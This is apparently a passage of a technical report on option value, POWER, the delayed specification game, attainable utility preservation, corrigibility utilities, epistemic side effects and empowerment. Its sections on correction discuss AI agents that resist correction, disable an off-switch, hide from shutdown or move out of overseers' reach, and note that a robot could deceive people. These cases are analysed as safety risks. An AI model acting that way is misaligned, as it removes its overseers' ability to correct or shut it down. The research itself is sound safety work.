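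In one of his examples, a planner has a unit of farmland and can pave any part of it for highways now and more later, but can't turn highway back into farmland. Let x be the farmland left after the first period. Extra farmland adds value later only if the planner then wants to keep it, since the planner can otherwise pave it. The slope of the later value in x is therefore the larger of zero and the expected gain from keeping the extra land as farmland. That gain is linear in the planner's belief, so the slope is convex in the belief, and better information leads the planner to pave less now.

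As an example with invented numbers, suppose two reports are equally likely. Keeping the field rather than paving it would gain 4 after one report and lose 2 after the other. A planner who will see the report would keep the field only after the first, and so values the option to keep it at 4 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 2. A planner who won't see the report values the option at 1, the average gain from keeping the field. If the gain were 4 after one report and 2 after the other, the option would be worth 3 with or without the report, because the planner would keep the field either way.

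### Jones and Ostroy: flexible positions and changing beliefs

Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, extended the idea from irreversible projects to positions in general, including money holdings. They call one position more flexible than another if it leaves open a larger set of later positions at any given cost of moving. Cash is more flexible than a factory because its owner can cheaply exchange it for most other things.

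In Jones and Ostroy's account, an agent that expects to receive more information has more reason to hold a flexible position, because its beliefs will vary more. In the plug example, the firm's belief that X is right starts at 1/2 and moves to q or 1 − q when the signal arrives. The most the firm should pay to wait is q − 1/2, which is how far its belief will move.

This link holds only under some conditions, because a larger set of options can also substitute for information. Suppose a trader can sell at one of two fairs, only one of which will draw a crowd, and earns 1 at the right fair and 0 at the other. A basic licence covers both fairs. A full licence costs 0.1 more and also covers a local market that earns 0.8 for certain. The full licence is more flexible because it includes every option the basic one does.

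The full licence is better if the trader will learn nothing before choosing where to sell (0.7 against 0.5), but the basic licence is better if the trader will first learn which fair draws the crowd (1 against 0.9). With a signal of accuracy q, the basic licence is better when q is above 0.7. Here the prospect of learning makes the trader buy the less flexible licence, because the local market was mainly useful when the trader didn't know which fair to choose.

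The missing condition is that information is worth more in the more flexible position. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a later paper on the same debate, identifies this as sufficient for the irreversibility effect. Epstein's complete commitment always satisfies the condition, because information is worth nothing to an agent with no choices left. The trader's licences do not satisfy it, because full information is worth 0.5 with the basic licence and only 0.2 with the more flexible full licence.

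Economists have found similar failures in problems with a continuous range of options. Narain and colleagues discuss an example by Freixas and Laffont in which a larger first choice allows a wider range of second choices. The payoff from the second choice rises steadily in one state and rises and falls in a wave in the other. An uninformed agent always chooses the end of its range. Over one stretch, extending the range moves that end towards a peak of the wave, so the uninformed agent's choice improves in both states and information becomes less valuable. Narain and colleagues restore the irreversibility effect by changing the wave's shape beyond its first full cycle.

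### Epstein's saver

Epstein's best-known reversal arises with ordinary payoffs. A consumer divides her wealth among three periods. She can't recover what she spends, so saving is the flexible choice. First-period savings earn a known return and second-period savings earn an uncertain one. She may learn something about the uncertain return before deciding how much to save in the second period. Knowing that this information is coming can lead her to save less in the first period, even though saving more would leave her more wealth to use it on.

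Whether she does depends on her relative risk aversion α. Epstein uses the utility function

u(w) = w^(1 − α) / (1 − α)

for consumption w, or log w when α = 1. If α is below 1, the prospect of better information makes her save more. If α is 1, it makes no difference, and if α is above 1, she saves less.

For a numerical case, suppose first-period savings keep their value, second-period savings either quadruple or shrink to a quarter with equal probability, and she gives all three periods equal weight. Epstein's solution then gives the fraction s of her wealth that she saves in the first period:

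s / (1 − s) = ( E[ (1 + M^(1/α))^α ] )^(1/α)

Here M is the expected value of Z^(1 − α) given what she has learned, Z is the return on second-period savings, and E averages over what she might learn.

| Relative risk aversion α | Saved if she learns nothing | Saved if she will learn the return first |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 71.9% | 73.8% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 70.3% |

The changes are small and go in opposite directions. Information lets her use her savings better, which is a reason to save more. It also makes her later life better for any given amount saved, which is a reason to spend more now. The second effect is stronger for a consumer with a high α, because she strongly prefers even consumption over time and so takes part of the improvement immediately.

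Epstein also considers a firm that orders its capital before it hires labour and gets news about prices in between. Better news can raise or lower its capital order, depending on how easily labour replaces capital. It is hard to say whether a large or small capital stock is the flexible choice. Narain and colleagues therefore define the irreversibility effect as a move towards whichever choice leaves the most flexibility, and argue that on this definition the effect holds for Epstein's firm. They also point out that Epstein's condition is sufficient for the effect but not necessary.

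They conclude that the effect holds widely and that the real exceptions are "somewhat special" and probably unimportant in practice. The example of the saver makes this hard to accept in full. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* confirms that the effect fails when people are reluctant to shift consumption between periods (α above 1 in Epstein's model), and many economic models of saving assume such values.

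### Varying the goal instead of the information

The plug example and the world with death, cherry and apple both produce a preference for positions with more options, but for different reasons. The firm in the plug example keeps its options open because it doesn't yet know which one is right. In the other example, each agent knows which outcome it wants, and most agents avoid death because most of the possible favourites are other outcomes.

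Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, supplies a formula that connects them. He studied people choosing among menus from which they will later pick one item. Someone who is certain to want fish gains nothing if the restaurant also serves steak. Kreps considered people who never prefer a smaller part of a menu to the whole, but who may strictly prefer a combined menu to each of the two menus it came from. Under a further consistency condition, he showed that such a person acts as if uncertain about their own future tastes. The value of a menu M is then

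V(M) = Σₜ max over x in M of Uₜ(x)

where t runs over the possible tastes and Uₜ includes the weight given to each taste. In the plug example, the coin has the role of taste. The menu of both factories is worth 1 to a firm that will see the coin before choosing, and each factory alone is worth 1/2.

POWER has the same form, with reward functions as the tastes and the lotteries available from a position as the menu. A position's POWER is therefore what it would be worth to someone who will learn their goal only after arriving there. It can equally be an average over many agents, each of whom has always known its goal, so POWER doesn't assume that any agent learns its goal late, though some may.

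Epstein's all-or-nothing result carries over to power measures because it holds for each utility function separately. If one action leads to a fixed lottery and the other leaves choices open, a more informative later signal can't make the committed action better for any goal under which the open action was better before. So whatever the distribution over goals, the share for which staying open is better never falls as the signal improves. The open position's POWER minus the committed position's never falls either. In the two-door room, both quantities shift in favour of entering as the hint improves.

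This doesn't show that most goals favour the open action. Suppose the plug example's two outcomes, a factory that matches the market and one that doesn't, have independent utilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Waiting for the signal gains (q − 1/2) × d, where d is the gap between the two utilities, so an agent waits only if this exceeds c. With c = 0.1, 64% of goals favour waiting when q = 1, but only 36% do when q = 3/4. The original firm, whose payoffs are 1 and 0, would wait in both cases.

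Permuting the goals doesn't produce a majority either. Swapping the two utilities leaves the gap d unchanged, so the same action is optimal for both members of an orbit. For any positive cost, some orbits have a gap small enough that committing immediately is optimal for both members. The economic results show which way better information moves the choice, while the permutation theorems show which choice most goals favour at a given level of information, and neither can be derived from the other.

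Epstein's savings example shows a limit of the monotone result. For goals that value consumption, more savings always give more POWER, and a free forecast of the return never lowers the POWER of any given amount of savings. But POWER excludes the agent's current reward, and the saver gives up present consumption for every unit she keeps. If α is above 1, she saves less when the forecast improves.

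## An agent that does not yet know its goal

An AI assistant may start work before anyone has properly told it what they want. It can see the world but not its reward function, so, like the people Kreps studied, it has to choose a position before it knows what it will want there.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) models this as a delayed specification game between a human and an assistant. The human knows the true reward function R, while the assistant knows only D, the distribution that R is drawn from. At a random step t, the human reveals all of R to the assistant. Until then the assistant cannot learn anything about R, and its actions do not affect when the reveal happens. The paper compares the assistant to an Uber driver without a passenger, who waits where many different trips could start, and to an empty restaurant that prepares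 for a range of orders.

The game is a POMDP in which the hidden part of the state is the reward function. It is simpler than most POMDPs because the assistant's belief about R stays at D until the reveal and then becomes certainty.

### How POWER enters the solution

After the reveal, the assistant should follow an optimal policy for R. The open question is what it should do before that. Write R̄(s) for the average reward of state s under D, and suppose the assistant follows some policy until the reveal. Theorem 2.7 gives its expected return, scaled so that the weights on all steps add up to one:

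(1 − γ) × E[ R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(sₜ) ] + E[ γᵗ⁺¹ × POWER(sₜ, γ) ]

Both parts are averaged over the reveal time and the states the assistant visits. The first part is the reward up to and including the reveal step. The assistant doesn't know R yet, so it can only count on the average reward of each state it passes through. The second part is its POWER in the state it is in when R is revealed, discounted more the later that happens. If the reveal comes at step 10 and γ = 0.9, average reward has 69% of the weight and POWER has 31%. At γ = 0.99, POWER has 90%.

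The derivation takes only a few steps. From step t onwards, the assistant earns V*(sₜ, γ) for whatever R turns out to be, so before the reveal it expects the average of V* over D. Rearranging the definition of POWER gives

E[ V*(s, γ) ] = R̄(s) + (γ / (1 − γ)) × POWER(s, γ)

Multiplying by (1 − γ)γᵗ produces the last term of the reward sum and the POWER term.

In the 2021 paper, Turner and his co-authors chose the definition of POWER because it matched intuitions about power. In this game, they assumed nothing about power and asked how an agent should maximise its expected reward in a particular POMDP, and POWER turned out to be part of the answer. The distribution D is also easier to justify here, because it represents the assistant's own uncertainty about its goal. Thorstad objected that an agent's permuted goals don't motivate it, but this assistant has a reason to care about every goal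 possible under D, since any of them may be its own.

If every state has the same average reward, as when rewards are independent and identically distributed across states, the assistant should maximise only its discounted POWER at the reveal. The same holds as γ approaches 1, because any finite wait then has a negligible share of the total weight. If every state has the same POWER, only average reward matters.

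If the reveal never comes, γᵗ⁺¹ shrinks to zero and POWER drops out. The assistant can then do no better than maximise R̄, as if the average were its real goal. If the reveal comes at step 0, the assistant has no time to prepare. Quasi-option value disappears in both cases.

### A constant chance of being told

An assistant that knows its goal will be revealed at step 20 can do other things for a while and return to a flexible position in time, so its best action depends on the current step. If the reveal instead has a fixed chance p of happening at every step, the expected remaining wait is always the same, and the best action no longer depends on the step. Turner and colleagues recommend this assumption when only the average time until correction is known. If people correct the assistant after 20 steps on average, p is 1/20.

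Theorem 2.9 covers this case. Before the reveal, the assistant should act as if it were in an ordinary MDP with the reward

R′(s) = (1 − p) × R̄(s) + p × E[ V*(s, γ) ]

and the discount rate (1 − p)γ. The discount is shorter because the assistant has a chance of only 1 − p of getting through each step without the reveal. The V* inside R′ still uses the original γ, since it covers everything after the reveal. Solving a POMDP is extremely hard in general, while an MDP can be solved efficiently, so the theorem also makes the problem much easier to compute.

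In an invented example, an assistant stands in a corridor with two workshops and cannot leave a workshop after entering it. One workshop gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives 0, and the assistant considers each equally likely to be the rewarding one. The corridor gives no reward. With γ = 0.9, the average V* is 0.5 × 10 = 5 in a workshop. It is 0.9 × 10 = 9 in the corridor, because an assistant that learns R there can enter the rewarding workshop on the next step.

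| | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the reveal | 20 steps | 5 steps |
| Shortened discount rate | 0.855 | 0.72 |
| R′ in a workshop | 0.725 | 1.4 |
| R′ in the corridor | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| Average reward per step if it enters now | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average reward per step if it waits | 0.31 | 0.64 |

The last two rows discount future steps at the original rate. At p = 0.05 the assistant should pick a workshop at random, and at p = 0.2 it should wait. The two choices are equally good when p = (1 − γ)/γ, which is 1/9 here. An assistant with γ = 0.99 would wait as long as the reveal took fewer than 99 steps on average.

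The assistant knows equally little about its goal in both columns. It favors the corridor because it expects to learn the goal soon.

### The warning about correction

Turner and colleagues warn against building assistants that maximise POWER until someone corrects them, though the theorems might seem to recommend it. An agent that shares our environment may stop us from correcting it so that it can better pursue its present objective. It may also wander so far away that we can no longer easily reach it.

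The game cannot represent either problem, because the reveal comes at a random time that does not depend on where the assistant is. Suppose a second corridor leads to the same workshops and gives a reward of 0.1 per step, but is out of radio range. At p = 0.2 its R′ is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 9.1 = 1.9, higher than the first corridor's 1.8. R′ counts the assistant's ability to use a correction even where no correction can reach it, so an assistant that maximises R′ goes to the second corridor and waits for a message that never arrives.

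An assistant that understood the radio problem and wanted only to serve the true R would stay in range, because free information never lowers its expected reward. It would even have a reason to ask for the reveal sooner. This holds only if correction gives the assistant information about a goal it already has. If correction would instead replace its goal, the assistant has no such reason to welcome it. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) took the more pessimistic view that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", since most possible goals conflict with ours.

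Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli also write that a formula for an agent that weighs its task against its options does not provide a way to train an AI system to have that motive. They consider training the harder problem.

### Attainable utility preservation

A method that predates this game keeps an agent's options open while its designers correct its reward function. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot with a badly written reward function. The designers can fix the function after a mistake, but if the robot has already broken expensive equipment, the fix comes too late. The paper's method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them.

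Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the largest discounted return the agent could get under auxiliary reward function i if it took action a in state s and then acted optimally. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty for an action is

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where Scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅) and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, with values of 10, 6 and 4 if the agent does nothing and 10, 3 and 5 if it pushes a crate. The penalty is 0 + 3 + 1 = 4 and the scale is 20, so with λ = 0.67, pushing the crate costs the agent 0.134 in reward.

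The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues drew each state's reward uniformly between 0 and 1, and found that as few as five of these random reward functions were enough to produce cautious behaviour. They argue that this works because an agent's ability to achieve one goal usually goes with its ability to achieve others. For example, breaking a machine hinders every goal that needs it.

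The penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. If the agent compared the present with its starting state instead, it would be penalized for changes it did not cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If it compared the present with a world in which it had never acted, it could have an incentive to undo its own good work. A robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt could collect the reward and then throw the vase away to reduce the penalty, because the vase would have been destroyed if the robot had never acted.

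Turner and colleagues take the absolute value, which penalizes gains as well as losses, to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. Designers don't object to an agent becoming better at the right goal. But suppose the agent expects them to switch it off if it does nothing. Hiding in the factory would then raise its ability to pursue every auxiliary goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from hiding.

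Comparing single steps doesn't fully solve this problem. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has two steps in which it can disable its off-switch. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so disabling it immediately incurs a penalty of only 1. Comparing it with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount rate of 0.996 used in the experiments. The version of AUP that learns without a model of the world failed the off-switch test for this reason. The proposed remedy is for the agent to simulate several steps of inaction after each option and compare the results.

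### How AUP differs from the game's solution

AUP looks like a solution to the delayed specification game, and Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli rewrote the game's reward to bring out the resemblance. With a constant chance p of the reveal, the assistant can maximise

R̄(s) − (p / (1 − p)) × E[ V*(s∅, γ) − V*(s, γ) ]

where s∅ is the state it would be in at that step if it had followed some fixed default policy, such as doing nothing. The average reward R̄ has the place of the main reward, and p/(1 − p) has the place of λ. It is about 0.05 when p = 0.05 and 0.25 when p = 0.2, so the assistant should be more careful if it expects a correction soon.

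Unlike AUP's penalty, this formula has no absolute value, so the assistant loses reward when its abilities fall below the default and gains reward when they rise above it. The solution to the game therefore seeks POWER, while AUP penalises gains in ability as much as losses. The comparison with the default doesn't affect the game's solution because it subtracts the same amount whatever the assistant does, whereas in AUP the choice of comparison can change the best action.

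Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive AUP, or any other existing method, as a solution to their game, and that choosing the comparison and whether to use the absolute value remains "more of an art than a science". The warning about correction is one reason to keep the absolute value, because an assistant that gains nothing from extra POWER has less incentive to avoid its designers.

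### Two gridworld tests

The game does provide a way to grade AUP. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli let an agent act for ten steps, then replaced its policy with an optimal one for a held-out reward function. The agent's score was the discounted reward from the first ten steps plus the optimal value of the state it had reached. They compared an AUP agent, with 20 random auxiliary functions and λ = 0.01, with an agent that maximised only the reward for reaching a goal square.

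The experiments used two small grids. In Options, a crate blocks the way, and taking the quickest route to the goal means pushing it into a corner, where the agent can't get it back out. In Damage, a person paces back and forth across the route, and the agent can bump into them.

They used three sets of held-out reward functions. The first was 1,000 random functions, with each state's reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The second was the "true" function that the designers presumably wanted, which gave a reward of 1 for being at the goal and −2 for causing the side effect. The third was the true function with its signs reversed, to test whether the agent could still be redirected to the opposite goal. The table gives the AUP agent's score minus the other agent's.

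| Held-out reward function | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Random: share on which AUP scored higher | 78% | 49% |
| Random: mean difference | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Random: median difference | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| True function | 472 | 495 |
| True function reversed | −2 | −20 |

At γ = 0.996, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 250, so a permanent penalty of 2 per step totals 500. The advantages of 472 and 495 therefore show little more than that one agent caused the side effect and the other did not. The mean advantage on random goals is about 0.06 per step in Options and 0.005 in Damage. The result for Damage is close to chance, and Turner and colleagues say they don't know why the two grids differ.

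The small losses on the reversed function are more informative. After ten steps, the AUP agent had caused no side effect and could still cause one if its new goal required it, while the other agent could not undo what it had done to the crate.

These tests don't show how much the details of AUP contribute. An agent that stood still for ten steps in Options would also leave the crate alone, and would miss at most ten steps of goal reward out of a possible 250. It would probably score almost as well on the true function, but the comparison doesn't include such an agent. Turner and colleagues also tried the penalty without the absolute value, so that the agent was penalized for gains in ability and given a bonus for losses. It behaved the same as the AUP agent for the first ten steps and got the same scores. The experiments therefore support the scoring rule, which separates careless from careful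 behaviour, more than they support AUP's particular formula.

### Penalising impact when the world is hidden too

AUP needs the current state to compute Qᵢ(s, a). If the agent has only a belief b, an obvious extension is to use Qᵢ(b, a), the best return it can get from that belief. In the room with two unmarked doors, suppose an auxiliary goal gives 0.9 to outcome B and 0.1 to outcome C, and the agent has one chance to read the labels. Reading them raises its attainable value from 0.5 to 0.9, so AUP penalizes it by 0.4 for learning something useful, which gives it a reason to stay ignorant. If we drop the absolute value to fix this, AUP no longer penalizes hiding from shutdown.

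Nayebi took a different approach in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. His belief-based penalty uses k auxiliary functions uᵢ that give each hidden state a score between 0 and 1. If b is the agent's belief before its action and b′ its belief after the action and any human reply, the penalty is

(1/k) × Σᵢ | E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ] |

where E_b[uᵢ] is the average score under belief b. The comparison with doing nothing is still there, because he assumes that doing nothing leaves the world as it is, and so leaves the belief unchanged. One of the auxiliary functions can be 1 if the off-switch works and 0 if it doesn't. If an agent is 90% sure that the switch works and then moves a cabinet that has an even chance of crushing the cable, its confidence falls to 45%. With two other auxiliary functions that don't change, the penalty is 0.45/3 = 0.15.

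The agent can compute this penalty without planning for each auxiliary goal. However, the uᵢ score states themselves, whereas the original penalty scored what the agent could achieve from them, so Nayebi's version protects an ability only if someone writes it into the auxiliary functions, as with the off-switch.

Hiding the state can also leave large changes unpenalized. Suppose a valve is equally likely to be open or closed, and the agent turns a handle that switches it from one to the other, without seeing the valve. The valve has certainly changed, but the agent's probability that it is open stays at 0.5, so the penalty is zero. An agent that saw the valve would have received the full penalty of 1 for that auxiliary function.

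The penalty can also be positive when nothing has changed. If the human's reply gives the agent an 85% reliable hint about the valve, the agent's belief moves from 0.5 to either 0.85 or 0.15. If b′ includes what the reply revealed, the penalty is 0.35 in both cases.

### What Nayebi proves

The penalty is one of five utilities that Nayebi adds up with different weights. In descending order of weight, they reward the agent for waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch usable, making only true statements, having low impact and doing its task. He uses a version of the off-switch game in which the agent can act, ask for approval or switch itself off, and neither the agent nor the human sees the whole state.

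The weights have to be far enough apart that no gain on a lower utility can make up for a loss on certain higher ones. If task utility lies between −1 and 1 and the smallest possible non-zero impact penalty is 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy his conditions. If the smallest penalty were 0.001, the weight on low impact would have to be more than 2,000 times the weight on the task.

Given such weights, Nayebi proves that in a single round every optimal policy asks for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and has zero impact penalty, and pursues the task only within those limits. The proof takes the utilities in order and shows, for each one, that replacing a policy's violations with the safe alternative raises total utility. Unlike the permutation theorems, this result needs no symmetry, because the weights alone determine which action is optimal, whatever the assistant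 believes.

The low-impact step assumes that a truthful message with zero penalty is always available. This is a strong assumption, because a task goes ahead once the human approves it, and almost any useful task changes something that an auxiliary function might score. If no message avoids the penalty, the definitions could favour true but discouraging messages that lead the human to refuse, since low impact outweighs the task.

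A corrigible agent in this sense need not be helpful. Nayebi's counterexample is a human who approves everything, including harmful actions. To show that people benefit on average, he assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever the evidence favours doing so, and that shutdown has a non-negative expected value.

He also allows for errors in the utilities a system has learned. In a single round, the probability of any violation is at most a constant times the total error. With the weights above, the constant is about 11, so the bound guarantees a violation probability below 1% only if the error is less than 0.001, in a total utility that can vary by more than 100.

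The result for many rounds has a stricter condition: the immediate gain from behaving safely has to exceed any possible gain from later rounds, which is difficult for a patient agent. For the low-impact part, the four safety weights all have to be at least as large as the weight on impact, and the condition can then hold only if γ is below 1/9, whereas the gridworld agents had a γ of 0.996. Nayebi acknowledges that raising weights isn't enough for patient agents and suggests limiting the size of rewards. His multi-round guarantee of benefit to humans is weaker still, because it requires the average task utility of every safe round to reach the maximum possible and even then allows no error.

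### What other people know

People affected by an agent may also be unable to see the whole state. A robot can preserve everything in a house and still leave its owner worse off by moving the keys. The keys are as reachable as before, but the owner doesn't know where they are. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) use the title term for changes that an AI system makes to what others know or believe when its objective doesn't mention those beliefs.

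A robot can have such effects on itself. If it clears a table by throwing everything over its shoulder, it no longer knows where the objects are, and its own POWER over beliefs falls. Klassen and colleagues focus on effects on people, which are harder to detect because nobody can observe a belief directly. These include false beliefs, ignorance, and true beliefs that lead to harm. In one example, Bob wrongly believes that the mall is closed and that it would be safe if it were open. There is a pandemic, so an assistant that truthfully tells him the mall is open may get him infected.

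After the robot finishes its task, the method adds to its reward the return that a human can expect from then on. The robot sees the whole state, but the human sees only part of it. The robot therefore needs a value V(h, s) that depends on both the true state s and what the human has observed so far, h, because s determines how the world will respond and h determines what the human will do. In a fully observed world, the state alone would determine the human's expected return.

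In the experiments, a robot cooks in a kitchen with two cupboards, and a human comes in later. The human did not see what the robot did and cannot see into closed cupboards. The table gives the extra cost to the human for three kinds of robot.

| Situation | Allows for the human's limited view | Ignores the human | Assumes the human sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human needs the dishes | 0 | 7 | 0 |
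| Human needs the utensils | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Human needs the dishes and checks only one cupboard | 0 | never finishes | 0 |
| Floor is wet and a warning sign is in the robot's way | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Open cupboard shows food that has expired | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The robot that ignores the human puts everything in the corner cupboard because that is quickest. The robot that assumes the human sees everything puts it all in the right-hand cupboard, which would be the shortest walk for someone who knew where to look. The robot that allows for the human's limited view puts each item back where it was, which lowers its own reward by 4.

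The wet floor example shows most clearly why reachability isn't enough. Knocking over the sign doesn't alter the floor or the route to the fridge, so a human who could see the water would lose nothing. But the human in the experiment relies on the sign to know about the water, and without it they slip and get hurt.

The expired food example shows that even information that takes no effort to get can hurt someone who draws the wrong conclusion from it. The human sees food through the open door, wrongly assumes it is fresh and eats it. The robot closes the door, which helps in this case but amounts to withholding a true fact for the person's own good. Klassen and colleagues grant that whether such an effect is good or bad is often a matter of perspective, and that several people may want different things.

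They wrote the possible human policies by hand for these experiments. In an earlier workshop paper, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith suggested that the robot could estimate these policies by sampling possible human goals and simulating how a person with the same actions and a limited view would pursue each one. This requires the robot to know what the person can see. In the third row of the table, the robot wrongly expected the human to check both cupboards, but putting things back still worked because it requires very little of the human.

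Their reward has no direct penalty for a false belief. A robot that deceives someone loses nothing unless it estimates that the deception lowers that person's expected return. The reward also has trouble representing a person whose goal is just to find something out. Nayebi's assistant does lose utility for every false statement, but his impact penalty depends only on the assistant's own beliefs, so it would not register a fallen sign unless an auxiliary function depended on signs.

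## Empowerment: how far an agent's actions can change what its sensors register

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 to measure how much an agent can influence its world, counting only influence that its own sensors can pick up. Unlike POWER and attainable utility preservation, which both start from a set of possibly random reward functions, empowerment uses no rewards.

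Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, illustrate the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would say they are better off owning one, even if they have no bottle to open and have never compared how their lives might go with and without it. Empowerment measures this kind of preparedness. One hypothesis behind the research is that evolution produced organisms that behave as if they were maximising their empowerment when they have no specific goal, though Salge and colleagues grant that the evidence is not conclusive.

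### From actions to sensor readings

The definition treats the world as a communication channel, with the agent's actions going in and its later sensor readings coming out. Information theory measures uncertainty about a reading S by its entropy H(S), in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a reading that is certain has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between S and an action A is

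I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A)

which is how much uncertainty about the reading disappears, on average, once we know the action. Empowerment is the largest value this can take:

𝔈 = max over p(a) of I(S; A)

Here p(a) is the probability that the agent picks action a, and the maximum is the channel's capacity. A can also be a sequence of actions, with S the sensor reading at the end of the sequence. The best p(a) is used only to score a situation. An agent that seeks empowerment moves towards situations with high scores, rather than picking its actions at random from p(a).

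If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can produce. On a large open grid, an agent that can move one square or stay still at each of five steps can end on any of 61 squares, which gives 5.9 bits. In a corner it can reach only 21 squares, or 4.4 bits. In the webcam world with four pixels and 50 steps, an agent that began with pixel 2 can produce eight final images, or 3 bits. An agent that began with pixel 1 can produce only one, so it has 0 bits, which Salge and colleagues treat as equivalent to death.

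When actions have random results, empowerment is the logarithm of an effective number of outcomes. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, computed it for a taxi on a grid of 25 squares, where each move has a 20% chance of going in a random direction. Over three steps, the scores range from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits, equivalent to a free choice among about 5 to 16 outcomes. They are low in the corners and higher in the centre, and they rise near a waiting passenger, because picking someone up is one more way to change the world. The scores were therefore higher in places that matter for the taxi's job, although the calculation didn't include that job.

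Empowerment allowed for limited sensing from the start, because it measures how actions affect a sensor reading, S, rather than the state of the world. Jung and colleagues describe empowerment as combining control over the environment with the ability to observe it. Salge and colleagues suggest that evolution would therefore select against limbs whose effects an animal can't perceive, and against senses that detect nothing its actions can change.

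The dark cellar from the webcam section shows how empowerment differs from POWER. An agent there can push some dust to the left or to the right. If the camera shows the dust, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment, and if it doesn't, the agent has none. POWER for goals about the dust is the same in both cases, because the agent knows which way it pushed. Empowerment leaves out effects that the agent can't see, even if it can predict them perfectly. For example, giving money to a distant charity adds nothing to the donor's empowerment if they never hear what became of it. Many later papers avoid this by letting S be the future state itself instead of the sensor reading.

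### The two-door room in bits

In the room with two unmarked doors, let S be the outcome the agent gets. If the hidden coin toss put B behind the left door, opening that door always gives B and opening the other always gives C, so the room has 1 bit of empowerment. It also has 1 bit if the coin landed the other way.

An agent that doesn't know how the coin fell gets B half the time from either door. Its choice makes no difference to the probabilities of B and C, so the empowerment computed from its belief is 0 bits. With a hint of accuracy q, it can get the outcome it is trying for with probability q. This is a standard noisy channel, with a capacity of

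1 − h(q), where h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

This is 0.19 bits at q = 3/4 and 0.39 bits at q = 0.85. A weak hint adds proportionally less to empowerment than to POWER. The hint with q = 3/4 raises the room's POWER halfway from its value with no hint to its value with marked doors, but it provides only 19% of the full bit.

Salge and colleagues give the general rule, which they credit to Philippe Capdepuy. When empowerment is computed from the agent's belief, its value with no knowledge of the state is at most its average value with partial knowledge, which is at most its average value with exact knowledge. In the room, these three values are 0, 0.19 and 1. The reason is the same as for POWER. For a fixed way of choosing actions, mutual information is convex in the channel's probabilities, so empowerment, the maximum over ways of choosing actions, is convex too.

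The agent doesn't need to know the whole state to get the full value. Salge and colleagues define an optimal context as the least information that is enough for this. In the room, it is the single bit that tells the agent which door leads to B. The colour of the walls adds nothing, because it doesn't affect what the doors do.

Three comparisons that the report made earlier with POWER come out the same way in bits:

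| First option | Second option | Bits at the true state | Bits at the agent's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two shuffled doors | Leaving, with one outcome | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Three paths, two of them shuffled | Two shuffled doors | 1.58 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Three shuffled doors | Two labelled doors | 1.58 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

Hiding the state closes the gap in the first row, widens it in the second and reverses it in the third.

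The choice between the two columns matters in practice because Salge and colleagues say they mostly compute empowerment from the true state, which credits an agent with options it doesn't know how to use. For a safe with a million possible codes, empowerment at the true state is 1 bit, since one code opens it and the others don't. For a person who doesn't know the code, every code has the same one-in-a-million chance of working, so empowerment at their belief is 0 bits. Turner and his co-authors restricted POWER to the policies an agent knows because a lottery ticket example raised the same problem.

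*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky 2026), a working draft, proves a general version of this. Suppose an agent could always reach a certain target if it knew the state, but two of the states it considers possible call for different actions. To guarantee reaching the target, it must either find out which state it is in or have an action that works from both. In the two-door room, this could be a lever that puts B behind the left-hand door however the coin fell. An agent with such a lever for each outcome has the full bit of empowerment without needing to learn anything about the coin.

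### Plans fixed in advance and plans that respond

Most empowerment calculations are "open-loop", meaning the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions before it starts. In a "closed-loop" calculation, later actions can depend on what the agent senses along the way. If the agent can predict everything it will sense, the two calculations give the same answer.

Suppose the doors have labels that the agent can read only after it enters. An open-loop agent has to choose between "enter, then go left" and "enter, then go right". Both lead to B half the time, so its choice carries 0 bits about the final outcome. A closed-loop agent can choose between "enter, then open the door marked B" and "enter, then open the door marked C", which gives 1 bit. The open-loop calculation misses this bit because it leaves out the agent's ability to read the labels. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make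 little difference in most scenarios, though they mention an example by Capdepuy in which it raised empowerment. For an agent that is uncertain at the start and learns as it goes, feedback can account for all of its empowerment over the final outcome, as it does here.

A common way to compute the closed-loop version uses directed information, which adds up what the actions contribute at each step:

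Σₜ I(A₁ … Aₜ ; Sₜ | S₁ … Sₜ₋₁)

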